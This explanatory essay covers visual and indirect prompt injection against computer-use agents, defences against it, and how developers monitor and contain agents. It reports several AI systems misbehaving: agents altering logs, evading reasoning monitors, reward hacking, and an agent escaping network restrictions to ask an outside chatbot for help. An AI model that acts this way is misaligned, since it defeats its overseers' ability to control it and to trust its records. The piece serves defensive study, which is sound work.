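An agent that works from screenshots receives a ticket site's own content, adverts and user comments as a single image, with no record of who supplied each part. A filter that checks only the page's text will miss words inside an advert's picture.

The model may also read text in an image that people don't notice. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples from 2025. In one, an AI browser read text in a screenshot that was too faint for people to notice. In the other, the planted words became visible only after the system had shrunk the image.

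An attacker can also change what a model perceives without adding any words. Small changes to an image's pixels can shift the encoder's vectors enough to make the model, for example, choose the attacker's product from a page of search results. Researchers often find these changes using the model's weights or a similar model they can examine. This probably makes closed commercial models harder to attack this way than with a written instruction.

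*MIRAGE* found that how realistic planted content looked didn't predict whether the attack succeeded, so a filter that only removes crude-looking fakes wouldn't be enough.

A screenshot can also fail to show where a button leads, because that address is in the page's code. An agent that sees only the screen can't tell a genuine "Sign in" button from one that opens an attacker's page.

### One attempt and many

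An attacker can often try more than once, for example by posting a new comment every day. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

Real attack attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 99 per cent by the hundredth. Some attacks probably failed almost every time, while others succeeded easily.

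Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 therefore reports both the number of successful attempts and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. In the computer-use test, an automated attacker refined on the same scenarios made 200 attempts at each. The browser test used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario. The table gives results for models with extended thinking and no extra safeguards.

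| Model | Computer use, attempts | Computer use, scenarios | Browser, attempts | Browser, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

About 15 of the 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded (0.54 per cent), all in the same scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios. Someone running an agent on a particular website therefore can't rely on the average, because that site may resemble the one scenario that failed.

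The results also depend on the setting. Mythos 5 resisted more attempts than Sonnet 5 in computer use but far fewer in the browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test, according to VentureBeat. On a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt.

### When the attacker can adapt

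A test with fixed attacks measures resistance to attacks that someone has already written. In *VPI-Bench* (2025), an early test of this kind for computer-use agents, Claude Sonnet 3.7 carried out the planted task on an Amazon page 31.67 per cent of the time, compared with 4.44 per cent for the older Sonnet 3.5. Zhang and colleagues later found that several defences cut the success rate of *VPI-Bench*'s pop-up attacks to nearly zero.

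People can adapt their attacks as they go. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and averaged 3.13 per cent in the computer-use scenarios.

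Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5 per cent of attempts but still failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the contestants weren't running out of attacks that worked. The contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

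Anthropic later tested newer models on 1,130 attacks that had worked against several models in a follow-up contest. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison. The attacks were also fixed, so the result can't show how either model would do against someone who kept revising them.

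How well a model resists prompt injection depends heavily on how capable the attacker is. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) used 16 cooperating AI agents to attack models in 100 scenarios. When Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios through the first 150 attempts. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, the copy resisted in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66 after the full 320. Three leading open models each resisted in one scenario.

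These tests used only text tools, and the researchers had switched off the defences that Google runs outside its Gemini models. The planted goals were mostly harmless, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose them so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising a harmful request. A model might more often resist an instruction to steal a password, but an attacker could build a harmful result from steps that each look harmless.

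Zhang and colleagues made visual attacks adaptive. They added pop-ups to copies of ten websites, with ordinary messages such as a request to sign in again. Clicking one led to an attacker's page or download. A language model could rewrite each pop-up up to ten times in response to the defence. The attack succeeded against a screenshot-based agent 91.87 per cent of the time, averaged over ten defences. The original pop-ups succeeded 92.0 per cent of the time against the same agent with no defence, so on average the defences gave almost no protection.

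The best defence against the original pop-ups, a detector called SnapGuard, had cut their success rate to 24.3 per cent. After the rewriting, the success rate against SnapGuard was 78.3 per cent. The visual simplicity of the test pages, rather than anything deceptive in them, had triggered most of SnapGuard's alarms.

These results all come from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and the rates for the best commercial models may be much lower. The test also resembles ordinary phishing, since an expired session is a plausible reason to sign in again and many people would click the button too.

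### Planted false pages

A page with false information can mislead a search agent even if it contains no instructions. Someone could publish a fake concert review that names the wrong opening band, or put a false date under a real photo of the stage. The risk that the agent repeats the false claim is the chance that it finds the page multiplied by the chance that it then relies on it.

The chance that an agent repeats a false claim from a web page can be high. In the earlier experiments, false statements placed directly in the prompt could make a model give a wrong answer to a question it could otherwise answer correctly. PoisonedRAG (2024) tested a system that had to retrieve the false text itself. Researchers added five false passages for each target question to a collection of millions, and the system gave the answer they had chosen about 90 per cent of the time. The system searched once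 and read only the top five passages, so the planted ones could take every place. An agent that searches several times would have more chances to find a contradiction.

Comparing sources works well against honest mistakes. If three pages are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently, at least two are wrong with probability

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028,$$

so going with the majority reduces the error rate from 10 per cent to 2.8. If two of the pages copied the third, the rate stays at 10 per cent. An attacker can also publish as many agreeing pages as the agent is likely to read.

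The agent therefore needs a source the attacker couldn't have created, such as the concert hall's own listing or the user's photo. Checking for planted instructions won't help, because a fake review doesn't contain any.

### Defences that lower the rate

In adversarial training, developers generate attacks and train the model to continue with the user's task despite them. Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 2.5, and IT Brief reports that attacks succeeded less often without a substantial loss of performance on ordinary tasks. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model that attacks its browser agent in simulation, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. Still, neither OpenAI nor the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects to eliminate the problem. A trained model resists attacks like those it was trained on, but Argon's results show that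 a stronger attacker can find others that succeed.

Detectors check content for planted instructions before the model acts on it. Anthropic's detectors reduced the success rate of attacks against Opus 4.8 from 7.03 to 2.09 per cent in coding, but only from 7.14 to 5.11 per cent in computer use. Planted instructions may be harder to detect in a screenshot than in text, although the two tests also used different scenarios, which may account for some of the difference.

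Anthropic's "auto mode" adds a second classifier, which blocks dangerous tool calls. With both layers on, attackers broke one of the 129 browser scenarios for Opus 4.8 and none for Opus 5. This is the strongest result for any of these defences, but zero out of 129 is still compatible with a true rate of about 2 per cent, since

$$0.977^{129} \approx 0.05.$$

The test also counts only attacks, so it doesn't show how often auto mode blocks a legitimate step.

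False alarms can make a detector unusable. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector on their own attack pages, and the attack's success against the screenshot-based agent fell from 91.5 per cent to zero. But the detector also raised an alarm on 38.9 per cent of harmless pop-ups for that agent, and on 76.7 per cent for one that also read the page's elements. If one pop-up in 1,000 were hostile, the lower rate would produce about 390 false alarms for every real attack. The drop to zero is also limited evidence of protection, because the 91.5 per cent was the success rate of the original pop-ups, before any rewriting. An attacker who adapted to the retrained detector might get past it too.

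Another defence in the same study checks whether each proposed action fits the user's task. In 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages, it blocked the agent that read page elements, yet adaptive attacks on that agent succeeded 74.1 per cent of the time.

### Limits that don't depend on the model's judgement

Some designs can guarantee that planted text won't cause certain actions. Kurakin and colleagues list CaMeL among the systems that borrow principles from computer security. It separates the user's trusted request from untrusted content in three steps:

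1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out.
2. A second model reads the untrusted pages and extracts values such as a price, but can't call any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from and refuses to send it anywhere the rules forbid.

The comment on the ticket site could make the second model extract the wrong price, but it couldn't add a purchase to the program. The guarantee covers which actions the system takes and where data goes, so a page with false information can still lead to a wrong answer. In its developers' tests, CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of text-based tool tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system.

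Computer use is much harder to protect this way. The first model has to write its program before any model has seen the page, but an agent working from screenshots needs to see each screen before choosing the next click. A system is agentic because its observations decide its next action, and this also lets planted text influence what it does.

Simpler limits work for any agent. An agent with no access to the user's email can't leak it, and one whose browser opens only approved sites can't reach an attacker's page. These guarantees hold as long as the software enforcing them has no flaw, but they are narrow, because an approved ticket site can still display a stranger's comment that contains hostile instructions.

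### Google's measures for Gemini 3.5 Flash

Google combined several of these defences when it built computer use into Gemini 3.5 Flash. Quiros (2026), in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, says the company used adversarial training aimed at computer use and offers businesses two optional safeguards. One asks the user to confirm sensitive or irreversible actions, and the other stops the task when it detects an injection. The detector is a setting in the developer's request in the sample code from Google's *Uso do computador*, so an application's protection depends partly on its developer.

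Google's recommendations to developers, as listed by Search Engine Journal, also include running the agent in a sandbox, limiting it to approved sites, filtering user-supplied text and keeping logs. The sandbox and the list of approved sites are the only measures here that set firm limits regardless of what the model outputs. Training and detection reduce the number of successful attacks, and confirmation depends on the person noticing that something is wrong.

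It is hard to say how well the package works. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* points out that Google didn't support its claims about the training with published research or attack tests. The closest evidence comes from tests of the next model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, with text tools. When Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's outer defences and attacked with Argon, 3.6 Flash resisted in only one of 100 scenarios. With the defences on, a weaker attacker limited to 25 attempts succeeded in six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The outer defences may account for some of that difference, but the second attack was also easier to resist, so the comparison can't show how much.

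## Supervising systems that act through tools

A vision-language model that answers in one step gives a supervisor only the answer to examine. An agent also leaves a trail of crops, searches and clicks, so agents might be easier to supervise. If the ticket agent adds a VIP pass that nobody asked for, someone can go back and find the click. This hopeful argument needs four things to be true:

1. The harness records every tool call.
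2. The record includes everything that shaped the result.
3. The recorded steps caused the result.
4. Someone can review the record in time to prevent harm.

Recording the tool calls is the easiest part, because the harness runs them all. It also has to save what each tool returned, since a logged click at (1240, 610) is useless without the screenshot, and a web page may change after the agent reads it. The agent must not be able to edit the log, because agents have altered such records before. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they had changed parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated from the Hugging Face break-in.

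### What a record leaves out

When an agent crops a concert photo to read a banner, the harness can save the crop so that an auditor can later check whether the banner names the tour. The crop shows what the model received, but not how the model interpreted it. The auditor can detect a misreading only from what the model wrote or did next.

Some models do more of their visual reasoning in vectors. Mirage, the model that did well on jigsaws, doesn't turn its internal image representations into pictures. A harness could save those vectors, but an auditor couldn't tell by reading the numbers whether the model was representing the right puzzle piece.

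Training a model to work without a tool also leaves supervisors less to inspect. ZwZ reads small details without zooming, so it produces no crops for them to check. This loss is small if the model would have ignored its crops anyway.

Written reasoning could become less complete too. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers the use of looped Transformers in GPT-6 Astra. A looped Transformer passes its vectors through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an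 industry standard for monitorability.

### When a recorded step didn't matter

A complete record can still mislead an auditor. When researchers replaced DeepEyes's crop of a glove with noise, the model still generated text saying that the crop confirmed the glove's material. In an ordinary run, the log would contain a clear picture of the glove, a remark that the picture confirms the guess, and a correct answer. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the model checks its guesses, but the same model might keep a wrong guess even after receiving an equally clear crop.

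Citations raise the same problem. An agent might recall an architect's name from its weights, search for a page that gives the same name and cite that page as its source.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. A clear crop or a reliable page is good evidence that the answer is right, however the model reached it, but poor evidence that the model will get the next answer right. To judge that, the auditor would have to rerun the task with a different crop.

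When a tool takes an action, its effect is easier to trace. A click on "Pay" caused the payment, whatever the model's reasoning was. It is less clear why the agent clicked, since it could have been following the user's request, making a mistake or obeying instructions in a stranger's comment.

An agent's written reasoning may help a reviewer, but it can also mislead one. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) describes what METR found in an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. An automated monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it had access to the reasoning and about 50 per cent when it didn't. The model's justifications seem to have made the monitor less likely to flag its actions. This was a single incident, and a monitor without the reasoning might also flag many harmless actions, so the result doesn't show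 that monitors should ignore reasoning. A developer could run the monitor both ways and investigate when the results differ.

### Monitoring the reasoning

A reasoning monitor is usually a second language model that reads an agent's chain of thought and tool calls and flags signs of misbehaviour. The monitor depends on the agent writing down something revealing. OpenAI therefore measures how much incriminating information a model's reasoning contains when the model misbehaves, according to a passage from its system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI runs some tests under ordinary conditions and encourages the model to evade the monitor in others.

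OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability decreased from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its real reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

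Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases. If Astra got 40 flags, it might have misbehaved 50 times, with the monitor catching 80 per cent, or 100 times, with the monitor catching only 40 per cent. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, so the second possibility is probably too pessimistic, but we can't rule it out from the number of flags alone.

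OpenAI's results concern written reasoning. To extend them to agents that reason with images, testers could give a monitor the text alone, the images alone or both, and compare how often it detects misbehaviour. If an agent cropped a photo of a crowd to one stranger's face but wrote only "checking the background", the saved crop would reveal what it had done. Agents that save their intermediate images might therefore be easier to monitor than agents that only write, while models that reason in internal vectors might be harder.

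Another approach is to monitor the vectors themselves with activation probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they collect a reward without doing what the developer intended, and that probes can detect it. Goodfire sells tools for examining models, so it has a commercial interest in this result. In principle, a probe could detect misbehaviour in visual reasoning that never becomes text, but its developers would first need examples of that misbehaviour to train it on.

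### Reviewing a million tasks

Google DeepMind used a prototype monitor to review about a million tasks by coding agents, Diario TI reports. At five minutes per task, a person would need more than 83,000 hours to review them all, or about 40 years of full-time work. Developers therefore use AI systems to select what people review. Most of the events the monitor flagged were misunderstandings or overeagerness rather than attempts to do harm.

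OpenAI's monitoring has four layers, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) describe:

- Activation probes screen the model's internal activity. OpenAI also sends on a random 5 per cent of the activity they don't flag, so an event the probes miss still has a one-in-20 chance of further review.
- A reviewer model reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls.
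- An investigating agent reads the longer history and can run code to reconstruct what happened.
- For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The company's most advanced training runs and its employees' coding agents skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation of running the monitored models. If the same ratio applied to GPT-5.5's $25.50 computer-use tasks, monitoring would add about $5 to each.

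An earlier OpenAI monitor for coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts that people had to review, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*. Many came from deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported. This is encouraging, but it can't show how many cases the monitor and the employees both missed.

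Monitoring also has gaps in coverage. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's system in July and August. They found that about 10 per cent of the internal coding traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have escaped review between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems they found. Anthropic reviews some of its traffic by sampling only 0.2 per cent of it. If an incident involved 100 transcripts, the chance that the sample included at least one would be

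$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{100} \approx 0.18.$$

Even when a monitor raises an alert, a person may not see it promptly. OpenAI alerts people only during working hours, except for its most advanced training, and METR found that Anthropic's human reviews ran days late. According to Diario TI, one of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September.

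A late review can still help a developer fix the system, but it can't stop a payment that takes one click.

### Asking a person first

The harness can wait for the user's approval before an irreversible step, but asking about every action would take too long. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task on OSWorld 2.0. At ten seconds each, approving them would take a user 53 minutes, more than half the time a person needs to do the median task by hand.

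An agent that asks for approval only before risky steps saves the user time, but the user may still approve requests without reading them carefully. Suppose an agent makes five requests per task and one request in 500 is harmful. The user would see a harmful request about once every 100 tasks. If they got used to approving harmless requests and carefully read only one in five, they would catch about 20 per cent of the harmful ones. With a safer agent, they would probably catch a smaller share, because they would have even less reason to keep reading.

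The wording of a request also affects whether a user can judge it. A user can't tell what "Allow click at (1240, 610)?" would do, but one who reads "Pay £114 for one seat on 15 May, including a £30 VIP pass?" has a good chance of noticing the pass. Where possible, ordinary software rather than the model should take the purchase details from the basket, because a model that has followed a planted instruction may also describe the purchase wrongly.

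### Limiting what an agent can do

Developers can also restrict an agent's access in advance, so that preventing harm depends less on someone noticing it. A common principle is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task requires. Every limit makes the agent less useful in some way, as the ticket purchase shows.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
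| Read-only tools | The agent can't buy anything. | The user has to make the purchase. |
| Least privilege | The agent can't spend more than a preset amount or read the user's email. | It can't fetch a confirmation code that the site sends by email. |
| Sandbox without internet access | Code that the agent runs can't reach the user's files or other computers. | The agent can't check live prices or buy the ticket. |
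| Confirmation before payment | The agent can't pay without the user's consent. | The user has to be available, and the seat may sell out during the wait. |

Even read-only tools can do some harm, because a search query goes to someone else's server and the agent could include private information in it. A crop tool that runs inside the harness avoids this problem. Strict limits suit an agent that only inspects images, because it loses almost no usefulness when restricted to tools like this.

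Strict limits hinder agents much more when they need the web or a working computer. In August, OpenAI wrote that stronger isolation had brought great cost and delays to its research on frontier models. Many workloads for Astra were still on hold because they didn't meet the new requirements.

### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent was taking a search test that was supposed to run offline. After its searches failed, it got past the network restrictions and sent an outside chatbot 18 requests for help with the task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

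The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports. But the automatic shutdown didn't trigger, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. Under a rule OpenAI had published in August, its teams should pause an activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If this alert was in that category, the run continued for five times as long as the rule allows.

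OpenAI then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further with simulated attacks. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

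During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws and barred internet access in its frontier training. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so more difficult routes may exist.

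In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can stop a research job's model from producing further output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every request for model output must include a job number. If someone cancels that number, the software refuses further requests within 35 seconds. It also refuses all requests if Control Room fails. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only once a person or a monitor decides to intervene. If most of the delay in September came from making that decision, a faster switch would have saved little time.

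Outside checks are still at an early stage. METR and Redwood reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in October and said they hadn't verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since agreed to give METR and three other evaluators access to its internal models and systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

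The pause did not lead to a general halt. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. A week later, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relayed accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic employees that some unreleased models were more capable but harder to control. Both companies described specific delays and safety measures, but neither announced that it would stop releasing models.

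### Limits or better-aligned models

Developers agree that they need both limits and alignment, which here means training a model to respect its instructions and boundaries, but they disagree about which to rely on more. In September, OpenAI called alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave containment the main role during research, but gave that role to alignment tests and close monitoring once employees use a model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that employees can connect models to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, so a sandbox offers less protection at that stage.

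The case for relying on alignment is that an agent needs access to be useful, and a capable agent may find gaps in the restrictions placed on it. OpenAI concluded from the July break-in that sandboxes alone aren't enough. A model that doesn't try to escape is safer than one that keeps looking for ways out, and it can work without asking permission at every step.

The case for relying on limits is that developers can't yet verify alignment well. They test a model in situations they have chosen, and it may behave differently in others. As models become harder to monitor, part of the evidence that they are aligned weakens. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year reasoning monitors will very probably be inadequate for their current uses. METR concluded in its October review of Anthropic's risk report that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because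 of the safeguards, so this reassurance will weaken as models improve.

In an essay on 22 November, Pachocki argued that companies should agree on a shared limit on capability and not exceed it until they can monitor their models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). One condition for exceeding the limit might be a monitoring method other than reading a model's reasoning. No company has announced an agreement to follow this proposal. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* instead proposes requiring developers to document their safety evidence in a structured form before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

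For now, it seems best to put firm limits on irreversible actions wherever the agent can still do its job under them, and to rely on alignment mainly where the job needs broad access. A spending cap barely hinders an agent that buys tickets, but someone who wants an agent to run their whole office has to trust the model with much more.

Combining a model that rarely attempts harm with limits on its actions helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000, and the limits stop 90 per cent of harmful actions in ordinary tests. If the limits stopped the same share of the model's own attempts, harm would occur in one task in 10,000. But those attempts may come mostly from runs in which the agent is looking for gaps in the limits. If the limits stop only half of them, the rate is one in 2,000. Developers therefore need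 to test their limits against agents that are trying to get past them.
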